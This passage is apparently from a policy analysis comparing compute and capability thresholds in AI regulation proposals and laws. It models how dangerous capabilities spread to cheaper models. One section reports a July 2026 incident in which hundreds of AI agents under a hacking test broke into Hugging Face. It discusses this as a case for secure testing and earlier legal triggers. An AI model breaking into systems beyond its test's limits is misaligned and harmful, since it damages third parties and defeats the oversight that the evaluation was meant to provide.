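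Each year by 1 September, the head of the agency would have to check whether the thresholds for high concern were adequate and fix any that weren't. thezvi objects that the agency should also drop thresholds that have become unnecessary. The objection is sound for the frontier half of the tier but weaker for the hazard half, where relaxing a threshold by mistake may be impossible to undo. The bill puts both halves in one tier with the same review and the same duties, so a small old model with one dangerous skill would need the same four permits as the largest new one.

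Open-weight models fit badly into this system. The agency would judge deployment applications partly on whether the developer can trace how people use the model, keep it out of places without adequate AI laws, prevent risky modifications and shut it down. thezvi points out that nobody can do these things once the parameters are public, and that users can also train away the model's safe behaviour. The bill nevertheless directs the agency to weigh the benefits of open release and to avoid automatic decisions. On thezvi's reading, the agency would have to refuse every open high-concern model or ignore its own criteria.

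A fast track, with a form of less than two pages, covers specialised systems such as weather forecasting, fraud detection and image generators. thezvi thinks an exemption should depend on what a system can do, since its stated purpose proves little. Jules Robins, who also read the bill, feared that developers could train very powerful models for a narrow task and get broad abilities as a by-product. For example, a good enough forecaster of supply and demand might have to learn to predict much of what happens in the world.

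Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the whole proposal an unconstitutional system of prior restraint. A more practical complaint is that the bill lists what the agency should consider but seldom sets a standard for what is enough, so a company could spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model without knowing whether it would be allowed to release it.

A year later, CAIP published a narrower bill (Center for AI Policy, 2025) that exempts developers who spend less than $1 billion on training and those who make AI with limited applications. All other developers would need an independent auditor's approval and then a federal permit before deployment. At the chip prices Heim and Koessler assumed in 2024, $1 billion buys about 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP, nearly three times the compute used to train Grok 4. As chips get cheaper, $1 billion buys more compute, so the threshold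 rises in compute terms without any official decision. This is the wrong direction for a known hazard, because the same money buys more ability every year, and a developer who spent $900 million training a dangerous model would be exempt.

### Thresholds that end in a ban

Under CAIP's bills, a developer can get a permit for a powerful model by showing that it is safe enough. Other designs add a compute threshold that no developer may cross, at least until governments agree to lift it.

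An informal proposal posted online has two such lines, called Frontier and Horizon. Above the Frontier line, government or international inspectors would watch the training run, test the model at several points and pause the run if it looked dangerous. A fixed share of the run's compute would go to these tests. Above the Horizon line, training would be illegal by default. A developer could get an exception only if a supermajority of an international expert board and every government party to the rules agreed.

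Both lines would rise a little every day on a published schedule. The proposal gives no rate, but a rise of about 0.44 percent a day would match the past growth of frontier compute, which is fivefold a year. The daily steps are meant to avoid the jump in capabilities that could follow the end of a complete pause. If someone discovered a more efficient way to train models, the expert board could vote to lower the lines quickly.

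These lines move on a schedule instead of following the frontier. Developers would have to wait for the Horizon line to rise before training a larger model, so the schedule would determine how fast the frontier could advance. Neither line is a hazard floor either. The proposal acknowledges that people could misuse models below the Frontier line, and suggests testing these models after training but before they have contact with the public.

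In his essay *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposes a fixed cap and also sorts models by autonomy, generality and intelligence. A model has strong autonomy if it can carry out tasks with many steps and little supervision, strong generality if it can do many tasks it wasn't trained for and learn new ones, and strong intelligence if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best. The essay's appendixes use these traits to define five tiers.

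| Tier | Trigger | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three traits | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Depends on risk and use; possibly an approved safety case |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | Stricter safety case, plus controls such as a kill switch that nobody can remove |
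| RT-4 | Also above 10^27 FLOP in training or 10^20 FLOP per second in use | Prohibited | Prohibited |

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk of major harm stays below an authorised level.

The first four tiers compare models with people, so a model stays in its tier when a better rival appears. That makes them more stable than an index, but the traits are a poor guide to particular hazards. Aguirre's examples put GPT-4 (strong only in generality) and AlphaFold (strong only in intelligence) in the same tier, RT-1. A tool that designs dangerous proteins could also be in RT-1. Its developer would have no duties before training, and the duties before deployment would depend on how the national authorities judged its risk.

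The training cap is twice the compute used for Grok 4. If the compute used in the largest run grows fivefold a year, it would reach the cap about five months after Grok 4. The other cap limits the speed at which a model may run to the rated speed of xAI's Memphis cluster in July 2024. A cap of this kind covers a risk that all the training thresholds miss, which is that a developer gets more out of an existing model by using more compute on each answer.

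Aguirre suggests that the United States could first ask companies to stop runs above the cap, then within about a year require them to register every run above 10^25 FLOP. An international agency would later take over oversight. It could lower the cap to offset better algorithms, and raise it given good enough evidence of safety, which he suggests might mean provable guarantees. Below the cap, a developer of an advanced, general and autonomous system would be liable for any harm the system did, even if the developer was not at fault. Developers could avoid this strict liability in several ways, including by staying under a compute threshold at least ten times lower than the caps, which for training means at most 10^26 FLOP.

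Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* and the proposal with the Frontier and Horizon lines both count compute much more broadly than the EU does. Suppose a developer trains a small model with 2 × 10^24 FLOP, using data generated by a parent model the size of Grok 4. The EU counts only the 2 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below its systemic-risk threshold. *Keep the Future Human* adds the parent's training compute, for a total of about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, half the cap. This prevents developers from using distillation to lower their compute count, but it also gives a small and possibly harmless model about the same count as its parent. The proposal with the two lines also adjusts for arithmetic precision, so that an operation on 16-bit numbers counts as 1.2 operations on 8-bit numbers.

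*A Narrow Path* (2024), by the campaign group ControlAI, proposes to prevent anyone from building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) for 20 years, with a licensing system for powerful models.

A draft international agreement by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, has the lowest thresholds. It would ban training above 10^24 FLOP and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24. A single A100 chip could perform 10^22 operations in about a year. GPT-3, released in 2020, would be in the monitored band, and Grok 4 used 500 times the compute limit.

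The case for such low thresholds is that nobody knows how much compute a dangerous capability requires, and the amount keeps falling. An obvious political objection is that lawmakers who doubt that their own thresholds are necessary are unlikely to accept a ban that starts at a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of California's. Supporters can reply that governments chose those thresholds for political reasons. Both may be right, but a ban at 10^24 leaves a combined scheme no frontier to follow, since nobody could legally advance it.

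### Two informal proposals with an indexed line

A comment in the online discussion of CAIP's launch and an essay on a discussion forum also describe something close to a combined scheme. Both are informal, and neither includes legal text or an estimate of how many models its rules would cover.

The comment suggests that a government agency decide once a year how to measure the state of the art and what percentage of it triggers regulation. The agency would consult the large AI companies, academics, the public and open-source developers, and could change the rule between reviews in an emergency. It could also list specific capabilities that trigger regulation automatically, if they are well defined and measurable. The commenter saw no existential danger in the language models of the time and offered the idea tentatively.

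This design has both parts of a combined scheme, and its list of capabilities applies to a model at any distance from the frontier. But it lacks detail. If the agency chose a threshold equal to 10 percent of the largest run's compute, the rule would initially cover models within one order of magnitude of the frontier. A year later, if the largest run's compute had grown fivefold, that window would have widened to 1.7 orders of magnitude.

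A percentage also works better for compute than for test scores. If the best model answers 95 percent of a test correctly and the agency sets the trigger at 90 percent of that, the threshold is 85.5 percent. Scores can't exceed 100 percent, so the threshold can never pass 90 percent, however much the leading models improve. The agency would have to keep choosing harder tests, as Hobbhahn and colleagues propose. Their combined score wouldn't suit a percentage threshold anyway, because its zero point is arbitrary and a weak model can score below zero.

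The forum essay proposes three layers. The first is a compute threshold set at one hundredth of the training compute of the most capable publicly known model, so it would move without any change in the law. If that model were Grok 4, the threshold would be 5 × 10^24 FLOP, half the EU's. Crossing it would trigger the second layer, a compulsory test by an independent body for dangerous abilities such as autonomous cyberattacks, help with biological synthesis and self-replication. A developer could deploy the model only if it scored below a fixed limit in every area. The third layer would check models after release, using tools for inspecting their inner workings that, according to the essay, should be ready between 2028 and 2030.

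The fixed limits apply only to models above the moving threshold, so they don't act as a hazard floor for models below it. If the threshold grew fivefold a year, it would reach 1.25 × 10^26 FLOP in two years. A developer could then train a model with 10^26 FLOP, twenty times today's threshold, and release it without any of the tests, even if it could help a novice make a biological weapon. The essay's proposal would also cover fine-tuning runs that reach a capability threshold, which narrows the gap if someone is testing for them.

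The two proposals therefore differ more than they seem to. The comment would regulate any model that is near the frontier or has a listed capability. Under the essay's proposal, authorities could stop a model only if it is close enough to the frontier to be tested and then fails the test. In a combined scheme, either condition must be enough on its own, as in the comment. It is still reasonable to use compute to decide which models to test, but the compute threshold must then stay fixed or fall as algorithms improve.

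### State laws at 10^26

American legislators have chosen simpler designs. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting operations used in later fine-tuning. It distinguishes developers that only cross this threshold from those that also have annual revenues above $500 million.

The California State Assembly (2025) describes the bill as a light-touch transparency measure, much narrower than SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and a report on each model they release. Smaller developers above the compute threshold have lighter reporting duties. The bill does not require anyone to get permission to train or release a model.

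The law requires state officials to reassess its definitions every year and send recommendations to the legislature. Only the legislature can change the definitions. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, contrasts this with the EU, where the Commission can amend the threshold itself. The center argues that the definition of a frontier model should keep up with technical progress so that the category stays small. But the Commission hasn't set a new threshold yet, and the state law at least requires officials to review the definitions every year.

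If the legislature does nothing, the compute threshold will soon be far below the largest training runs. Two years of fivefold annual growth from Grok 4 would make the largest run 125 times the threshold. The revenue threshold would still keep most companies out of the upper tier, but it is unrelated to their models' capabilities.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began with a different test. The version that the legislature passed in 2025 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, according to the National Law Review's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025). Heim and Koessler estimate that a training run of 10^26 operations cost about $70 million in 2024. The cost condition would therefore have set the effective threshold, at about 1.4 × 10^26 operations, and falling chip prices would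 have raised it further.

The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* drops that approach. It replaces the earlier text with sections on transparency, reporting, disclosure by large frontier developers, and rulemaking. Like California, New York now uses thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in annual revenue. Companies that comply with one law should find it easier to comply with the other, but both laws will become outdated at the same rate.

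Illinois has joined California and New York with SB 315. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, counts it with those states' laws as part of an emerging consensus that developers should write and publish safety frameworks.

A bill in Utah would have used the same two figures. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that HB 286 passed a House committee without dissent, then died in the state Senate after the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill. Unusually, the bill would have required large developers to have a child protection plan for any chatbot with a million monthly users that minors could foreseeably reach. The user count is a fixed threshold for reach of the kind Röttger and colleagues discuss, but it would have applied only to companies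 already above the other two thresholds.

### A federal threshold that can only rise

In July 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would bring these rules to the federal level. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has three classes of developer:

- A frontier developer has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. It must publish a report with each new model and tell the government about serious safety incidents within 72 hours.
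- A large frontier developer has also, over the past three years, taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It must register, follow a published safety framework and pay for an independent audit every year.
- A very large frontier developer has taken in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion. It must hire a licensed verification organisation, which reports at least every six months on whether the company's safeguards are good enough.

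*Congress moves at tech pace*, an online commentary, estimates that the top class contains about five companies. It welcomes the compute line because an earlier draft used revenue alone, which would have let a rich laboratory with no revenue train frontier models without any duties. But a laboratory that spent $10 billion and earned less than $50 million would still have only the lightest duties.

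The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines this as the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model helping with certain weapons, carrying out an attack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control. This power comes close to a hazard rule because it depends on what a model might do and applies to all three classes of developer. But it covers only models above the bill's compute threshold, so it would not apply to a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, whatever its abilities.

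Under the bill, a new official in the Commerce Department would review the thresholds at least every two years and set them where they best separate the models and developers that present catastrophic risk from those that don't. The official would have to consider advances in algorithms and hardware, but could only raise the thresholds.

A hazard standard needs the opposite as algorithms improve. The official might know that dangerous models now fell below the line but be unable to include them without a new act of Congress.

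The bill allows the official only to raise the threshold, and doing so also has a drawback, because the same number defines the frontier and determines which existing models stay covered. If the official raised it to 10^27, a model trained with 5 × 10^26 would no longer be a frontier model. Its developer would have no future duties for it, and the Secretary would apparently lose the power to issue a new emergency order against it. If the official left the threshold alone, more and more ordinary models would come under the rules.

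The effect of Trahan's bill on state laws is still unsettled. According to her office, the bill would federalise the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). As introduced, it would have barred states from adding new substantive obligations on transparency, audits and incident reports. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised version with what she calls floor preemption, which would let more protective state laws stand. This floor is a legal minimum for the states and is unrelated to a hazard floor. The full text had not come out by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). If the change holds, a state could add a lower threshold, or a trigger based on a particular danger, to the federal rules.

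### The designs compared

The table leaves out the failed Utah bill and CAIP's second bill.

| Design | Lowest trigger | Highest trigger | Fixed or moving | Who may change it | Heaviest duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Policy, 2024 bill | 10^24 FLOP | Dangerous capability, or nearness to the frontier; a further level undefined | Both | The new agency, after a yearly review | Permits for hardware, training, parameters and deployment |
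| Frontier and Horizon lines (informal) | Frontier line, no figure | Horizon line, no figure | Moving, by the calendar | Rises by schedule; expert board can lower it | Ban by default |
| Keep the Future Human | One strong trait, or 10^25 FLOP for registration | 10^27 FLOP, or 10^20 FLOP per second in use | Fixed | International agency | Ban |
| MIRI draft agreement | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | Fixed | Bodies under the agreement | Ban |
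| Yearly index with listed capabilities (informal) | A listed capability | A percentage of the state of the art | Both | Government agency | Not specified |
| Three layers (informal) | Two orders of magnitude below the leading model | Fixed limits in capability tests | Both, but the tests apply only above the moving line | Line moves automatically | No deployment after a failed test |
| FRONTIER Act | 10^26 operations | $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending over three years | Fixed | Commerce Department, upwards only | Continuous outside verification; suspension in an emergency |
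| California, SB 53 | 10^26 operations | The same, plus $500 million in yearly revenue | Fixed | Legislature, after a yearly official review | Published safety framework |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | 10^26 operations | The same, plus $500 million in yearly revenue | Fixed | Legislature | Published safety framework |

Five of the nine designs, including the federal bill and both state laws, have several fixed thresholds and no moving one. The other four have a moving threshold. One of these changes with the date, and the other three depend on a model's distance from the frontier. Only the three-layer essay gives that distance as a number.

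Even fewer designs pair a moving tier with a hazard floor. In the three-layer essay, the tests for dangerous abilities lapse once a model is far enough behind the frontier. Only the 2024 CAIP bill and the online comment keep a dangerous model in scope however far behind it is, and of the two, only the bill is drafted as a law. The bill's floor is still incomplete, because nobody has to check whether a model below 10^24 FLOP is dangerous.

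## Which dangerous models a combined scheme catches and misses over time

A combined scheme is supposed to keep a dangerous model in scope after the frontier has moved on. How long it does so depends mainly on how quickly smaller training runs can reproduce the dangerous ability. A simple calculation can only illustrate the times involved, because it assumes constant growth rates and a single hazard that appears on a known day.

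### An illustrative calculation

Suppose the largest training run uses F = 5 × 10^26 FLOP, as Grok 4 did, and that the largest run grows by a factor of g = 5 a year. Both figures come from Epoch AI, and in November 2026 Epoch AI still put the growth rate at five. On day one, the model from that run turns out to be able to help a novice make a biological weapon, and no smaller model can. Better methods then cut the training compute needed for this ability by a factor of a each year. After t years, the cheapest model with the ability needs

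D = F / a^t

and a top tier with a window of w orders of magnitude starts at

T = F × g^t / 10^w

D equals T when (g × a)^t = 10^w. The top tier therefore loses the cheapest dangerous models after

t = w / log10(g × a)

years. With a window of 1, that is about 10 months if a is 3 and 8 months if a is 6. The original model stays in the tier for seventeen months. Its cheaper imitators drop out sooner because the threshold rises while the compute they need falls.

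A fixed floor at 10^25 FLOP lasts longer. The first dangerous model used fifty times that much compute, so the floor lasts until a^t = 50, which takes ln(50) / ln(a) years. That is about 3.6 years if a is 3 and 2.2 years if a is 6.

| Years since the hazard appeared | Top tier starts at (FLOP) | Cheapest dangerous model if a = 3 | Cheapest dangerous model if a = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^26 |
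| 1 | 2.5 × 10^26 | 1.7 × 10^26 | 8.3 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.25 × 10^27 | 5.6 × 10^25 | 1.4 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 6.3 × 10^27 | 1.9 × 10^25 | 2.3 × 10^24 |
| 4 | 3.1 × 10^28 | 6.2 × 10^24 | 3.9 × 10^23 |

After two years, the combination works as intended. The top tier has moved far above the dangerous models that take the least compute to train, but the floor still covers every dangerous model. After four years, some dangerous models are below both thresholds, whichever value of a is right. A floor fixed in compute therefore eventually misses some dangerous models too, though later than the top tier does.

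Widening the window doesn't help much. To keep the cheapest dangerous models in the top tier for two years, a regulator would have to set the threshold at 1/225 of the largest run if a is 3, or 1/900 if a is 6. Today those thresholds would be 2.2 × 10^24 and 5.6 × 10^23 FLOP. At either one, the top tier would cover more models than the EU's upper class does, which is too many for a useful top tier.

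How long the floor lasts also depends on the starting point. If a developer with better methods than xAI's had reached the same ability with 10^26 FLOP, the floor would have a tenfold margin instead of a fiftyfold one. It would then last 2.1 years if a is 3 and 1.3 years if a is 6.

### How fast the compute requirement falls

The value of 3 comes from a 2024 paper by Ho, Besiroglu and others, which covers language models from 2012 to 2023 and counts only pre-training. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) calls it the canonical paper on the subject.

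The value of 6 comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They combined 1,324 test scores, from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, into a single scale of capability. They then assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training compute in this way:

C = k × ln(compute) + b

Here k is the gain from more compute and b reflects the quality of the methods. The estimate of k, 0.168, is an average from comparing larger and smaller models within three generations of Meta's Llama, since the models in each generation share a training recipe. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

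The weak point is k, the yearly factor. The oldest Llama generation implies a value of 5, the next one 4, and Llama 3.1 about 20. Including statistical error, the range is 1 to 50. Ho and colleagues also tracked the models with the best methods for their size, whether or not they were the most capable, and got a factor of 9.

Other estimates vary at least as widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 6. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pooled four estimates to get about 2.5, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5, but that figure mostly reflects the compute needed to run a model rather than to train it. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* found published estimates from 1.1 to 300. Its author's best guess is 10, with an 80 percent chance that the true value is between 2 and 50. MIRI calculates 16 to 60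 for 2023 to 2025 and expects about 20 for the year ahead.

The next table shows how much this disagreement matters.

| Yearly factor a | Top tier with a window of 1 keeps the cheapest dangerous models for | Floor at 10^25 FLOP keeps them for |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 14 months | 9.6 years |
| 3 | 10 months | 3.6 years |
| 6 | 8 months | 2.2 years |
| 10 | 7 months | 1.7 years |
| 20 | 6 months | 1.3 years |
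| 50 | 5 months | 1 year |

Across the table, the top tier's figure changes less than threefold, while the floor's changes almost tenfold. The top tier's figure varies less because the growth of the frontier pushes small models out of the tier even when methods hardly improve. A regulator can therefore design a top tier with only a rough estimate of a, but can't say whether a compute floor will last one year or nine.

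Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. The full version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* distinguishes progress at the frontier from catch-up, the rate at which the compute needed for an existing capability falls. A hazard floor depends on catch-up, which may be faster than frontier progress because latecomers know the goal is reachable and can train on the leaders' output.

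That favours the higher estimates, but they rest on thin data. For each score on a general index of model ability, the post fitted a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model. The lines implied that the compute needed to reach a given score falls by a factor of between about 2 and nearly 30,000 a year. One critic objected to including Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, arguing that their developers had made up for weak methods with huge amounts of compute. Without those two models, the weighted average fell from about 60 to 44, while the median stayed at 16. Newer models may also be better prepared for the tests, which would make progress look faster than it is.

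DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025, used an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, and no model in the post's main data scored higher on the index. A floor at 10^25 FLOP would have missed it even at release. A commenter predicted that a year later some developer would match its score with about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, which is close to the bottom of the EU's lower class.

A compute floor might last longer than these figures suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that improved methods save much more compute in large training runs than in small ones. Over ten years, the saving at 10^16 FLOP could be as little as twentyfold, compared with a published estimate of 22,000-fold for the field. If the same pattern holds at larger sizes, *a* would shrink as the compute needed to train a dangerous model fell. But Epoch AI points out that the experiments stopped at about 10^18 FLOP,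 while the conclusions extend to 10^23. It also thinks that better training data, which the paper did not test, may explain most of the progress.

### How leaders stay ahead while capabilities spread

The calculation gives the smallest training run that could produce the hazard, but someone still has to do that run. According to Pilz and colleagues, the biggest spenders reach dangerous capabilities first and stay ahead, because better methods help them as well as their followers.

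Large investors have also increased their spending faster than anyone else and keep more of their methods secret, which widens their lead. OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019, but published almost nothing of the kind about GPT-4 in 2023. Outsiders have to wait for a leak, hire someone who knows the methods, or work them out on their own, so *a* may be smaller for them than for the leaders.

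Frontier developers' lead shrinks when performance on a task has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s, so bigger budgets have improved them almost not at all since. Some hazards may have a similar ceiling. Once a model can guide a novice through every step of making a known weapon, a better model increases the danger little, and every developer who reaches that level is equally dangerous.

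Cheaper hardware speeds up the spread. Pilz and colleagues report that the computing power a dollar buys in AI chips has doubled about every two years. At the chip prices Heim and Koessler used in 2024, a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP costs about $350 million. If both trends continued for five years, reproducing the hazard would cost about $250,000 in chip time with a = 3, and about $8,000 with a = 6. Staff and data would cost extra, but people unknown to any licensing office could afford sums like these.

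Pilz and colleagues want large developers to tell governments about the dangerous capabilities they discover, so that governments can build defences, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, before those capabilities spread. In a combined scheme, the top tier helps the floor mainly in this way. Examining the newest models shows which hazards exist, and regulators then have a few years at most to work out how to recognise them in smaller models.

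### The lag of open-weight models

The lag between closed and open-weight models indicates how long that period is in practice. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that open-weight models trailed closed ones by six to seven months in cyber capabilities. The best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored about as well as the leading closed models had half a year earlier. The UK AI Security Institute estimates a similar lag of four to seven months for cyber tasks.

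The lag is slightly shorter than the eight to ten months for which, by this calculation, the dangerous models that take the fewest resources to train stay in the top tier. That is mildly encouraging, because nobody can recall an open-weight model's parameters after release, so it matters which tier the model is in on that day. If open developers catch up after six or seven months, their models could still be in the top tier when they decide whether to publish, with one to four months to spare. At a yearly factor of 20, there would be no margin.

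But this assumes that open developers use about as much compute as calculated. With *a* = 6, matching the original model after six and a half months would take about 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp used a fiftieth of that. A developer training at DeepSeek's scale would never enter a top tier based on compute, however short the lag.

A top tier based on test scores would have a different problem, since it could miss open-weight models that trail the leader by six or seven months. Hobbhahn and colleagues propose updating their reference model every six months. If the regulator always picked the latest leading model, the threshold would often move out of such a model's reach just before its release, and only the floor could then catch it.

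### Distillation

One way to catch up with so little compute is to distil a larger "teacher" model into a smaller "student". *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) estimates that distillation can cut training compute by a factor of up to about ten. Its examples vary a good deal. In one set of experiments, the best students matched ordinary models with 60 percent less compute, a factor of 2.5. MiniMA, a small language model, took a fiftieth of the compute of the Llama 2 model it learned from. The estimate is also partly based on how much smaller the students were, which is a rough guide to compute and gives little indication of how much ability they kept.

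In the calculation, distillation divides the compute for the cheapest dangerous model by a factor k as soon as the teacher exists. The top tier then loses these models after

t = (w − log10(k)) / log10(g × a)

years. With k at 10 and a window of 1, t is zero. On the day the teacher is ready, a student with the same dangerous ability can sit at the very edge of the top tier, and it drops out as soon as the frontier advances. With k at 2.5, the tier keeps such students for five to six months. The floor at 10^25 loses a large part of its margin too. With k at 10, it lasts about a year and a half if a is 3, and eleven months if a is 6.

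This saving is in addition to the factor of 6 from Ho and colleagues, who left distilled models out of their data. MIRI's figures already include distilled models, so adding the saving to those figures would count it twice.

Pistillo and Villalobos also describe a developer who trains a teacher model above a compute threshold, never puts it on the market, and sells only a student model that stays below the threshold. They propose that regulators either apply the rules to every student model whose teacher was above the threshold, or lower the threshold tenfold for student models, which for the EU would mean 10^24 FLOP.

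Tying the student to its teacher suits a hazard floor better than lowering the compute threshold, especially if the regulator considers how dangerous the teacher was rather than how large. A student of a model known to help with weapons would then need a test, whatever its own compute. The lower threshold would cover many harmless students and still miss a few extreme ones, since a fifty-fold saving cuts a model's compute from 5 × 10^25 to 10^24. However, the link to the teacher is hard to establish when the student's developer is an outsider who collected the teacher's answers through a paid service and has good reason not to disclose it.

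### Compute spent when the model runs

Training thresholds also miss compute used at run time, for instance when a developer has a small model try a problem many times and keeps the best attempt. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the normal run-time compute usually makes up for training with about 100 times less compute. For mathematics and programming, they think using 100,000 to a million times the normal run-time compute could make up for training with 1,000 to 10,000 times less.

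At the lower of those rates, a model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP could match the dangerous model in the illustration on day one. It would be outside the top tier, and its training compute would be half the floor.

The user has to pay for extra run-time compute with every question, which limits the danger. A company with millions of customers can't spend a thousand times the normal amount of compute on each reply. But somebody who wants to make a weapon may need only a few hundred good answers, and could wait for them. The compute needed also falls over time. According to Tadepalli, the best direct estimate is that the run-time compute needed for a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science falls by a factor of 3.2 a year. At that rate, work that now takes a hundred times the normal amount would take the normal amount in about four years.

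The figures for how much training compute can be replaced by run-time compute come from models built before 2025. There must be a limit to this substitution, since a model that lacks the knowledge to answer a question can't find the answer by trying again. But the figures are good enough to show that training compute alone no longer determines what a model can do. Capability test results also depend on run-time compute. A model may fail with a dollar's worth of compute per question and pass with a thousand dollars' worth, so a capability floor has to specify how much the tester should spend. Otherwise a developer can keep a model out of scope by testing it with too little compute.

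### What a capability floor needs

A floor defined by capability doesn't go out of date the way a compute floor does. If the rule covers any model that can give a novice serious help with a known biological weapon, it covers a model with that ability trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP and one trained four years later with 4 × 10^23. Distillation and longer run times don't take a model out of scope either.

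This is true only if someone tests the small models. Suppose a regulator requires the test only for models above 10^25 FLOP. The legal definition of the hazard may be permanent, but in practice the floor lapses after the same 2.2 or 3.6 years, because nobody tests the models below that threshold.

The regulator could lower the testing line by the factor *a* each year to keep the original margin of fifty. It would have to guess *a*, but a wrong guess does less harm than a fixed line. If the regulator assumes *a* is 3 and it is actually 6, the margin halves every year and runs out after 5.6 years. Even if *a* is actually 10, the regulator has a little over three years to notice the mistake before the margin runs out, whereas a fixed line would use up the margin in 1.7 years.

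To notice this, a regulator would have to test some models below the line. It could take a sample of smaller models each year, starting with popular open-weight ones and those distilled from models already known to be dangerous. Whenever one of them showed a dangerous capability, its training compute would indicate how far the requirement had fallen for that hazard. This would be better evidence than the estimates above, which come from broad benchmarks and may not apply to weapons at all. The sample could still miss a dangerous model, and specialised tools such as protein-design models would need separate tests, because some of them were tiny from the start.

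### The Hugging Face intrusion

Danger can come from a developer's own systems, as it did in July 2026, as well as from small models that appear after the frontier has moved on. Soares reported that an agent running on two OpenAI models had compromised Hugging Face, an American platform for AI developers, in what was described as the first known case of its kind. OpenAI later dated the attack to 11–13 July in its August 2026 technical report. METR, which published its investigation the same month, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part during a test of their hacking ability.

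The top tier is best suited to a case like this. Grok 4 was the largest known training run, so a window of 1 would have covered both models if each had used at least 5 × 10^25 FLOP. A rule based on test scores would have covered them if they were close to the best models of the time. A fixed compute floor of 10^25 FLOP would also have covered them if each had used at least that much.

A capability floor for cyberattacks is less certain to help. The agents broke in during the kind of test developers use to find out whether a model has reached such a floor. If safeguards apply only after the test shows that it has, they come too late to prevent an accident during the test. A regulator would have to require secure testing conditions for any model that could plausibly reach the threshold. The top tier makes up for this weakness in the floor, because proximity to the frontier is a reasonable way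 to identify those models.

Whether the law would have applied in time depends on what triggers it. A rule that takes effect when a model reaches the market can't govern an accident with a model that is still in the laboratory. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer has to notify the Commission before a large training run, but the Act's duties fall on companies that put models on the EU market. The upper-class duties would have applied if OpenAI already sold both models there, but the case for applying the Act to either model would have been much weaker if that model was still internal.

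The Commission couldn't have enforced those duties anyway, because its powers began on 2 August, twenty days after the attack ended. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms, called the timing "an uncomfortable coincidence" and complained to Soares that Europe had stayed silent.

Faster reporting would not have stopped the attack either. OpenAI says it worked out on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. A 72-hour deadline like the one in the FRONTIER Act, counted from that day, would have required a report to the government by 23 July, ten days after the attack ended. Soares also mentions proposals in the United States for a kill switch, which would let developers suspend a model in an emergency. A kill switch helps only if somebody knows which model to suspend, and nobody knew that during the first week.

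Duties that begin with training would have had a better chance. The permits in CAIP's 2024 bill cover training and possession of a model's parameters, so an agency could have made secure testing a permit condition before the agents started work. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend internal use, but a break-in at one company, even one involving 700 agents, would probably fall short of the imminent catastrophic risk required for a suspension.

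## What a combined scheme costs developers and regulators

The cost of a combined scheme depends mainly on how many models are in each tier. That number keeps growing in a tier with a fixed threshold but stays roughly level in one whose threshold follows the frontier.

### How many models each threshold covers

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models would exceed each compute threshold up to 2028. They projected how much compute developers would use for training and divided it among models of different sizes according to past patterns. They also tested the method against known counts from past years, but this test can't show whether developers will keep dividing their compute in the same way.

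"Trends in Frontier AI Model Count: A Forecast to 2028" estimates that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a median of 165, and that between 45 and 148 will exceed 10^26 FLOP. Its median forecast for models within one order of magnitude of the largest training run to date is only 14 to 16 a year.

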